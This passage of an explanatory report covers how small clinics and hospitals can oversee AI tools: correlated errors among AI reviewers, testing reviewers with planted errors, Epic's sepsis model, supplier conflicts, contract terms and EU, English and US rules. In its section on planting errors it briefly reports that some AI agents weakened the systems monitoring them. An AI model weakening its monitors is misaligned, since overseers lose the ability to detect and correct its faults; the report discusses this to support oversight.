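- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
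- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Some overlap arises simply because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for this in a test of nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth

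9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A supplier that advertises a panel of AI reviewers may therefore be offering little more than one good reviewer.

Buying the reviewer from a different company seems the obvious remedy, but accuracy can matter more. The formula gives the share of notes with an undetected error when the scribe errs in 5% of them:

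| Reviewer's own error rate | No correlation | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

Switching to a reviewer from a different model family lowers the 4.1% figure by 0.8 percentage points, while halving the reviewer's error rate lowers it by 1.2. In Gorbett's tests, pairs of models from different families did not consistently share fewer errors, because differences in accuracy between pairs outweighed the lower correlation. A clinic should choose the more accurate reviewer and, if two are equally accurate, prefer the one from a different family.

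A plain rule is less likely to share a language model's mistakes. A program that compares each dose in a note with the pharmacy's list will catch a wrong number even if the sentence around it sounds plausible. The five software practitioners whom Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* said they turned whatever they could into automatic rules and left questions of context to people.

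### Whether there is an overseer to lose

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that using agents damages the human skills that oversight depends on. An agent produces plans, searches and reasoning faster than anyone can follow. The person in charge has to approve one step after another and gradually stops reading them. The skills needed to step in then fade, as Bainbridge warned. Developers also train models on human feedback, so careless approval could make later models worse. To preserve human oversight, the article recommends that developers build in deliberate pauses for thought, and that organisations rotate the work and keep staff in practice.

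Defenders of tools can reply that a small site had no effective overseer to lose. If nobody at a clinic reads the alerts, even an agent that misses 40% of failures would catch some that now go unnoticed. This reply is good for statistical work but weaker for what the staff already do well. A nurse who knows that a new template arrived on Monday may stop mentioning it once an agent is in charge of explanations, and the agent will then have less information.

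The reply therefore justifies adding an AI reviewer, but not dropping the quarterly chart review or ceasing to ask staff what has changed. The clinic could have the agent ask the ward staff this question before showing anyone its verdict, so that the verdict does not influence their answers.

### Planting known errors

An AI reviewer can fail too, and a site without an expert has no obvious way to notice. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. At a minimum, the reviewer should have no permission to change its own limits or delete its logs. Adding a second AI to check the first brings back the problem of shared errors.

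Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It puts two opposite statements, one of which must be true, to both models separately, such as "the dose in the note is higher than the dose in the recording" and "the dose in the note is lower". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models confidently choose the wrong statement, so models that never contradict themselves can still share many errors.

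Planting errors is more informative and cheap enough for a small clinic:

1. Copy 40 recent notes and their recordings into a test account, so that no planted error can reach a patient's file.
2. Check the notes against the recordings and correct them. At ten minutes each this takes about seven hours, but the clinic can reuse the set. Skipping this step is unwise, because Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy in every one of 98 notes that clinicians had written as reference examples.
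3. Put one error into each of 20 notes and keep a list. Ten could be additions or changes, such as a wrong dose or a physical examination during a phone call. The other ten should be omissions, such as a missing allergy.
4. Run the reviewer on all 40 in random order. Count the planted errors that it names correctly and the accurate notes that it flags.

The person who runs this test needs no statistical training, because whoever planted the errors knows where they are. A clinic can also plant 20 errors in an afternoon, so the test avoids the shortage of cases that makes dashboards slow at small sites.

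Twenty errors are enough for a rough answer. A reviewer that catches 80% of such errors should find about 16, and one that catches 30% should find about six. If the clinic requires at least 11, the better reviewer will fail less than 1% of the time and the worse one will pass less than 2% of the time. The exact rate remains uncertain, since finding 16 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 58% to 92%. The test also needs the 20 accurate notes, because without them a reviewer that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

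The result will probably be too favourable, because people tend to plant errors they can easily imagine, while the most dangerous errors are plausible enough that the scribe wrote them and the reviewer may accept them. The clinic should therefore add real errors from its own log and from other clinics with the same scribe. Omissions are also hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Their best methods also missed omissions when the note restated the fact in another section, so the test should include a few of these.

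The same approach can test an agent that investigates dashboard alarms. The supplier could let the clinic delete all blood counts from a copy of last month's data and see whether the agent identifies the missing data or attributes the alarm to a fault in the model. The clinic should repeat its tests after every update to the scribe or the reviewer. The clinic is unlikely to find equivalent evidence elsewhere. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms for governing AI in use, including monitors and automatic checks, and found that few had tested them in realistic conditions.

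Someone with clinical responsibility still has to decide what score is good enough, and whether a missed allergy should count for more than a missed follow-up date. If the AI reviewer finds only six of the 20 errors, the clinic can go back to checking a monthly sample by hand and send the supplier the 14 errors the reviewer missed.

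## When the supplier is also the overseer

A small deployer gets almost everything it knows about its AI tools from the supplier, although a test with planted errors gives it at least one result from another source. Suppose an 80-bed hospital buys a record system that includes a sepsis model. The supplier recommends an alert threshold, and the hospital accepts it because nobody there can suggest a better one. The hospital then turns on the supplier's monitoring tool, which reads the same records as the model through the same data feed. Each choice is sensible and costs little. Together they put the supplier in charge of the model, the threshold, the monitor and the data, although nobody at the hospital decided that the supplier should oversee its own product.

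A hospital's record system seems to strongly influence whether it uses AI. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading vendor used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with any other vendor. Part of that gap is probably due to the size of the hospitals that buy from the market leader.

A monitor from the same supplier as the model can repeat the model's mistakes. If the supplier trained the model on a poor definition of sepsis and the monitor uses the same definition, the monitor won't flag the resulting errors. If their shared data feed drops a laboratory code, neither will receive it.

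### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The independent evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations mentioned earlier, which a University of Michigan team including the physician Karandeep Singh published in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

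| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts on 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its alerts also gave doctors little new information, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

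The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the US public health agency, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh criticised Epic's definition as imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not call its analysis faulty.

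A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients showed how much the timing matters. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives three results for the same model at the same hospital:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

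The first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, but a doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the researchers suspected the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' suspicions. The model did little better than guessing before doctors showed any suspicion.

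This is the best argument for a second opinion from outside the supplier. A dashboard that included every score from the stay would have shown 0.87, higher than the figure Epic advertised. Its arithmetic would have been correct, with nothing hidden, and a small hospital would have had no reason to question the result.

### The same model in Houston

Harris Health, a public system in Houston, turned the model on in December 2022, a year and a half after the first Michigan study and in the same year that Epic released a successor. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023, with alerts set at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. They counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours. By that measure, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. Among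 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, the median warning time was zero minutes.

The sensitivity figure is less certain than it looks. The calculation leaves out 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts fell outside the six-hour window. With them included, the model gave a timely alert for 550 of 5,433 sepsis patients, or 10%. Elsewhere the article gives 1,126 as the number with an alert in the six hours before sepsis, which would raise the share to 21% but still leave about four in five without a timely alert.

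The model might work better at small hospitals than it did in Michigan or Houston. A study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals found that it performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the researchers suggested such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But a small hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find out whether this applies to it.

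Epic has long held buyers responsible for checking its sepsis model. It told Tech Brew (*Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse*, 2021) that the first Michigan study lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. It has also said that each organisation chooses its own alert threshold (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*). For the testing, Epic supplied a "validation utility", which its *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* describes as a way to see exactly how effective the model was at each health system. Hospitals without analysts were therefore responsible for checking the model, and the obvious way to do so was with another Epic product.

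### The replacement

Epic's second sepsis model was better than its first at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared the two. With both models set to catch 60% of cases, the first had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% and the second 13% to 26%. But by August 2025, Epic reported that only 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second model to predict sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

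It is unclear why so many had stayed. One reason may be the data needed to adapt the new model to local patients. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, and the hypothetical hospital, with 2,000 visits a year, would need 17.5 years to collect them. It could run the model without adapting it, but Wong and colleagues could not say how well that works, because all four health systems in their study had adapted the model.

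### Other models from the same supplier

Sepsis is unusually difficult to define, so Epic's other models are a fairer test of how far a buyer can rely on a supplier's figures. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a large health system in New York, combined the results of 22 outside studies covering 2.3 million patients. They compared the average AUROC from those studies with Epic's own figures.

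| Model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, to plan end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The evidence against the sepsis model is the strongest. All 11 sites in the analysis had an AUROC of 0.72 or less, below the bottom of Epic's range, although Wong and colleagues later measured 0.84 for the same model at one of their four systems, so it could perform as well as Epic reported in at least one place. The evidence on end-of-life care is weaker because two of the three studies covered only cancer patients. The third, of more than 200,000 older adults, found 0.82. The readmission gap is small, and Epic's figure for deterioration was about right.

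These results suggest that a buyer cannot tell from the supplier's figure alone which model will perform worse than claimed, though they do not suggest that Epic exaggerates everything. Results for the same model also varied widely between sites. For the deterioration model, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, but the lowest figure came from patients with Covid-19.

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it in care, to budget for local validation and monitoring, and to consider adapting it to their own patients. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site, and that it already advises customers to validate locally. Epic's first point fairly describes what it now sells, but more than 100 organisations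 were still using the old sepsis model in 2025, so the old results still mattered. The advice to validate locally is sound, but an under-resourced deployer cannot follow it alone.

### Who found the faults

The outside studies came mainly from institutions such as Michigan, Duke, Yale, Stanford and Vanderbilt, which have their own analysts. A few covered public hospitals, including Denver Health and Hurley Medical Center in Flint, Michigan, but none appears to have come from an independent small or rural hospital. The first Michigan study came three years after the sepsis model was released, and until then small hospitals using the model depended on someone at a university choosing to evaluate it.

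Outsiders also had little information about how well Epic's models performed. Physician's Weekly reports that the Michigan team complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic's model sheets are still available only to people at institutions with access. Singh argued that Epic's modelling deserved more scrutiny because Epic both developed models and owned a "walled-garden app store" through which hospitals get them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

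### The case for suppliers

Suppliers still have an advantage over any clinic or university because they can see faults across all their customers. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 45% takes 173 sepsis cases. A small hospital with 66 cases a year would need 2.6 years to collect them alone. If each of the 731 hospitals on Epic's second model had only that many cases a year, Epic could collect 173 in less than two days, provided the hospitals shared their outcomes. Pooled data helps only with faults that affect every site.

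Suppliers can also repair a model. Epic began work on its second sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and its design changes addressed several of the critics' objections. But three years after the improved model's release, fewer than half of the organisations using either version were using it. A supplier can fix a fault everywhere at once only if it can update every customer's model, and being able to do so carries its own risk.

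The third advantage is reputation, which gives suppliers a reason to care about results. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they adopted its model (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*). A model can still help even if it is less accurate than its supplier promised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a study of two children's emergency departments, found that another sepsis model performed below its vendor's figures. After it went live, children with sepsis received their first dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner. The change in deaths was not statistically significant, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

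Figures like Prisma's need the same caution, because an alert can change who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. A new model then leads doctors to diagnose 28 more patients with milder sepsis, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 15.6%, a 22% reduction, although the same 20 people die. Nothing suggests that this happened at Prisma, but a buyer cannot rule it out from the percentage alone.

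Reputation also protects customers only from faults that outsiders reveal, and suppliers benefit from wide adoption. In 2021 the news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other technical upgrades, as Becker's reported. It paid them through an "honor roll" that it started in 2017. Epic answered that the programme was voluntary, that it did not charge for the sepsis model, and that hospitals could meet the sepsis requirement with another company's model. This defence has merit, but a small hospital without another model would in practice have earned the money by switching on Epic's. The honour roll was still running in August 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026), but it is unclear whether Epic still pays hospitals through it.

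### Tools from someone else

Buying the monitor from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest but does not guarantee a good monitor. The World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, reviewed 18 tools that governments and international bodies used or recommended for governing AI. Its report, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), found "faulty fixes" in 38% of them. Some tools lacked ordinary quality checks, and others used measures outside the setting they were designed for. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, which build many of the AI systems under review, had developed or promoted some of the methods, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*.

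The review is three years old and did not test whether those companies had skewed the measures in their own favour. But borrowed measures are still a problem. Since 1978, US regulators have used a "four-fifths rule" as a rough screen for discrimination in hiring, which flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The fairness audit in Seismometer uses the same lower limit of 0.8 by default, which is why a group with a sensitivity of 64% passed in the earlier example, where the largest group had 80%. The model would miss 36 of every 100 sepsis cases in that group, compared with 20 in the largest group. The limit may be far too lenient for a potentially fatal condition, even if it makes sense for hiring.

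A certificate from an outside firm may not be enough either. Compliance-automation companies sell software that collects evidence of a client's security and privacy controls and helps the client get certified. In 2026 an anonymous author accused one of them, Delve, of producing identical audit reports, inventing evidence and sending the certification work to unaccredited firms abroad. Delve disputed this and said the reports were similar because they followed standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. Y Combinator, a start-up investor and early backer of Delve, later cut ties with the company, according to a TechCrunch report recounted in UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*.

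The departures of the clients and Y Combinator do not prove the accusations. Templates could well explain identical wording, but not invented evidence, if there was any. Careful and careless audits can produce the same certificate, so a clinic cannot tell them apart by the certificate alone. It can ask who did the audit, who paid for it, and which records the auditor examined.

### When one supplier fails everywhere

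A shared tool can be safer on average and still carry a larger risk of disaster. Suppose 700 hospitals each build their own monitor, and 5% of these monitors stop working in any year. About 35 hospitals then lose their monitor each year. If all 700 instead share one professional monitor that fails in only 1% of years, the average falls to seven hospitals a year, but all 700 lose their monitor in the same year. No hospital then has a working monitor that could detect the failure at the others. These numbers are invented, but two failures of ordinary IT tools show the same pattern. Neither tool oversaw an AI system, but both did for computers roughly what an outside monitoring service would do for AI.

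Kaseya, a US company, sells software that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in the software to send ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Kaseya estimated that the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served, many of them small. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain that was not itself a Kaseya customer, had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. Kaseya had also advised users to exclude its folders from antivirus scans, which left the software that monitored their computers partly unchecked.

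The second failure, on 19 July 2024, was an accident. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its intrusion-detection software, which crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted flights, banks and hospitals around the world. A team led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks it could observe. CrowdStrike rejected that finding, partly because the team had not confirmed which hospitals used its software.

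CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time. An organisation with a single IT contractor would have had to wait its turn. The company's own review found that a bug in its automatic checker had caused it to approve the faulty file. CrowdStrike had also released the file to all customers at once. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of the software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of update. The company then promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them.

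A faulty update to an AI monitor could be harder to notice than the computer crashes, which everybody could see. If an update loosened the alert limit at 700 hospitals, the dashboards would stay green. One check that does not run on the supplier's software, such as a nurse's monthly count of sepsis patients who had no alert, would give a hospital some chance of spotting the fault.

### Contract terms

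A small deployer can rarely choose its supplier freely, but a contract can keep the supplier from being its only source of information. Four terms would address most of the failures above:

- **Data access.** The deployer can export every score, alert, threshold and software version, with the time of each, in an ordinary file format and at no extra charge. It keeps a copy that the supplier cannot change or delete. A university or shared expert can then recalculate the results with a different definition of sepsis, as Michigan did.
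- **Notice of updates.** The supplier gives, say, 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, the default limits or the way the monitor counts cases. The deployer may delay a change unless it fixes an urgent fault. The supplier also says when a newer version performs better and how much local data that version needs, so that nobody stays on an old model unknowingly.
- **Outside testing.** The deployer may let anyone qualified test the system and publish the results, with patients' details removed. The supplier states how it defined each outcome, which patients it left out, and which scores it counted.
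- **Exit.** The deployer can turn off one model without losing its record system, a discount or a bonus, and keeps its logs afterwards. This matters most with record vendors, because replacing the whole system can take a small clinic a year or more.

Under these terms, suppliers may charge more for staged updates and exports, and a deployer that delays an update may keep a known fault for another month. Suppliers will also want to protect trade secrets, but a tester can measure a model's errors by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes, without seeing how the model works.

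Weak bargaining power is the larger obstacle. A clinic with five AI tools will usually get the supplier's standard contract, and a right to outside testing is little use if the clinic knows nobody who could do the test. A group of clinics that buys together has a better chance of getting the terms it needs and can split the cost of a tester. Even without those terms, a clinic can keep its own dated list of alerts and each patient's final diagnosis, which is enough to calculate a tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that were correct.

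## Whether legal responsibility can be delegated

Better contract terms give a clinic more information about its AI tools, but they don't change who must answer to a patient with the wrong dose on file. Delegating work to another person or a program is different from delegating responsibility, which means somebody else answers for the result. A restaurant can pay a pest-control firm to look for mice, but if an inspector finds any, the restaurant may have to close. A clinic can likewise pay a supplier to monitor its AI scribe, and the supplier may even promise to cover damages, but the patient or the regulator can still pursue the clinic.

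A deployer with no expert can meet its legal duty by buying a tool if the law requires only records or calculations, which software can supply. If the law requires a competent person to be in charge, software can help that person but cannot replace them.

### The European Union

Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26*, part of an online edition of the Act, sets out what deployers of these systems must do. They must assign oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings, who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also:

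- monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- inform the supplier and the authorities, and stop using the system, if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or people's rights.

A tool can keep the logs and do much of the monitoring, but the Act requires the overseer to be a natural person. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it does not define competence, require a statistician or state that the overseer must be an employee. A small firm could therefore probably train and appoint an office manager, or pay an outside expert, as long as that person can stop the system.

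IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves human oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether they have had any training or may switch the system off. A dated training record and a signed note from the director would show both.

The duty to stop using a system begins only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk, which leaves a gap that matters most at small sites. At the hospital with 66 sepsis cases a year, a dashboard could show no warning for years after a serious fall in sensitivity. The hospital could follow the supplier's instructions and never have a reason to stop, while the model missed more patients. An alarm that nobody reads creates the opposite problem, because it leaves a dated record that the deployer had reason to act and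 did nothing.

Six months of logs is also too little for a small site. The same hospital would have about 33 sepsis cases in that time, far fewer than the 173 it needs both before and after a change to detect a serious fall in sensitivity. It would have to keep its logs for years, as far as data protection law allows.

Suppliers have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 14* to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which arguably means that a supplier selling to small clinics must make its system understandable to those clinics' existing staff.

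Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since physicians in Qazi's trial were still influenced by the AI's errors despite their training. The Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control, and the Act has no equivalent rule for a sepsis model.

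A firm cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's draft view that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. US policy on medical software is nearly the opposite, because the FDA concentrates on AI that operates without a physician's involvement.

None of the deployer duties in Article 26 applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the changes came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates:

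| System | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before those dates | A council's benefits software | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Private deployers of older systems may have even longer to comply. If a system is on the market before its date in the table, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. If a small firm buys a hiring tool in early 2027 and the tool's design never changes significantly, the firm might never come under Article 26.

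The amendments did not change Article 26, but they weakened the Act's general duty on staff training. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A clinic therefore has some freedom over how much its receptionists know about a high-risk system, but the person who oversees the system must still be competent.

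### England

English rules for health software also require a named person. The NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy the software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration.

Under DCB0160, a family doctors' practice that wants to use an AI scribe must write a safety case arguing that the software is safe enough to use there, keep a hazard log of the ways it could harm patients, and plan how to monitor it. Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), a summary by a local committee that represents family doctors, adds that the practice must make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129. Doctors must correct and sign off every note, and the final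 text is "legally and clinically attributable" to them, so a doctor who signs a note in which the scribe got a dose wrong is responsible for the error.

Few practices have their own safety officer. Londonwide LMCs' *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* advises a practice to appoint one internally or within its network of neighbouring practices. Surrey and Sussex LMCs call it "unrealistic" for every practice to do so. The practitioner-level course costs £475 and has few places. NHS North Central London's *Digital Clinical Safety Report* warns that the course alone does not equip someone to do the job on their own. It recommends reviewing the safety case at least once a year and whenever the product gains new features, which could happen often with an AI scribe.

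Practices therefore get help with the work:

- NHS North Central London's *AI in practice* tells practices to complete DCB0160 with the regional NHS board's own safety officers. The process is quicker if another practice has already done it for the same tool.
- NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* offers practices an outside service, Bordercross, for £100 each. It combines the hazards that practices report into one log and tells them about additional risks.

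A GP practice that uses an outside service or a shared safety officer still makes the final decision. NHS England's *Guide for Software Risk Management in GP Practices* (2025) lists writing the safety documents, having a safety officer review them, and having the practice review and sign them off as separate tasks. The outside service can write the documents and the shared officer can review them, but the practice has to sign them off. Surrey and Sussex LMCs say practices remain responsible for compliance where the regional board offers no assurance.

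That signature protects patients only if the person signing understands the document. A partner with ten minutes to approve a forty-page safety case is in much the same position as a doctor approving a long AI-written note. The safety officer role also doesn't require the expertise that small deployers most often lack. The officer must be a clinician trained in managing risk, but may never have calculated a positive predictive value. A practice could fully meet the standard and still have nobody who can tell whether a model has got worse.

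The standard is also weaker in law than NHS England's description of it as mandatory suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current version, which dates from 2018. In general, a body with this duty must take the standard seriously but can depart from it for good reason. Parliament has since created a stronger duty, "must comply", which future versions are likely to use. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants wanted the standards to stay mandatory but said that they did not cover AI adequately and that compliance was not checked enough.

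NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. According to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, it held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 on whether to keep the safety officer role, whether experienced staff without professional registration should be able to qualify, and how to support small organisations. Opening the role to more people would ease the shortage. It might also bring in people with stronger data skills, though they would need a clinician's help to judge how a fault could affect a patient. NHS England does not appear to have published a new version by December 2026.

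### United States

The guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued in September 2025 comes closest to a national standard for how US hospitals should oversee AI. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025) reports that the guidance has seven elements and that key roles should go to people with technical experience. But the guidance is voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* quotes a passage that allows local validation and monitoring "to be flexibly interpreted" to suit any organisation.

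This flexibility makes sense for a 20-bed hospital, which has too few cases to follow a large hospital's monitoring schedule. It might instead check daily for outages and have a nurse read the records of missed sepsis cases. But the same wording could let a hospital say it follows the guidance when it only glances at a supplier's dashboard every three months.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification, Digital Health Insights reports. 24x7 Magazine's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* lists hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems as eligible, so a group of primary care clinics such as North Country may not qualify. The certification assesses how an organisation governs AI, not the products it uses, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. A hospital therefore can't earn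 it just by buying a well-regarded monitor, and a certified hospital could still be running a poor model.

Developers of certified record software must still disclose facts about each AI tool in what officials call a "model card", which gives hospitals some of the information they need to judge a model. In a letter on the plan to abolish this requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compares the card to a nutrition label. Like a nutrition label, the card helps only people who read and understand it. A clinic without an expert could still pass the card to someone who understands it. Without the card, that person would have to ask the developer for the information and might not get an answer.

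The plan is part of HTI-5, a proposed rule that would remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The government wants to lower developers' costs and sees no proof that the cards are useful in care. That lack of proof may partly reflect how few hospitals have someone to use them. ONC, the federal health technology office, says in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* that the change would apply from the date a final rule takes effect. Developers must keep disclosing until then.

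### Loosening oversight in stages

A law does not have to choose between checking every decision and checking none. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, on condition that a physician oversees it in three stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
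| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI takes over the work gradually while a physician continues to oversee it. The largest change comes after the hundredth patient, when later review replaces prior approval, because a review can correct a wrong prescription but not prevent it. The regulator could also limit harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

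If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. If they find none in 500, it is probably below about 0.6%. These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, which studies of automation bias suggest is possible, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

Sampling is slower to detect a problem. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contain an error. The chance of finding one in any given week is

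1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

or 18%, so the first error would take five or six weeks to appear on average. If the rate rose to 5%, the weekly chance would be 64%.

A small deployer could use the same approach but would need different numbers. A clinic that writes 1,000 scribe notes a month would reach its hundredth note in about three days, probably before it had dealt with a new template or a bad internet connection, so it should set a minimum time for each stage as well as a number of notes. A hospital with 66 sepsis cases a year would need more than seven years to reach 500 cases. Both would also need a rule for returning to full checks, for example after a software update or after two serious errors in a month.

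### Exemptions for small deployers

Colorado has tried both exempting small deployers and including them. Its 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law of its kind, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact, but would have exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from those duties. The Act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

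Colorado's new law has no exemption for small deployers, according to Alston & Bird (2026), but it requires less of all deployers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from governance and impact assessments to four protections: telling people about the system, explaining decisions that go against them, letting them correct their data, and giving them meaningful human review. A twelve-person firm that uses software to reject job applicants could do most of this without a statistician if the supplier tells it what the software relied on. It could buy a tool to send the notices and draft the explanations, but a person would have to do the review. That review would mean little if, as Green warns, the reviewer had too little time or information to disagree with the software.

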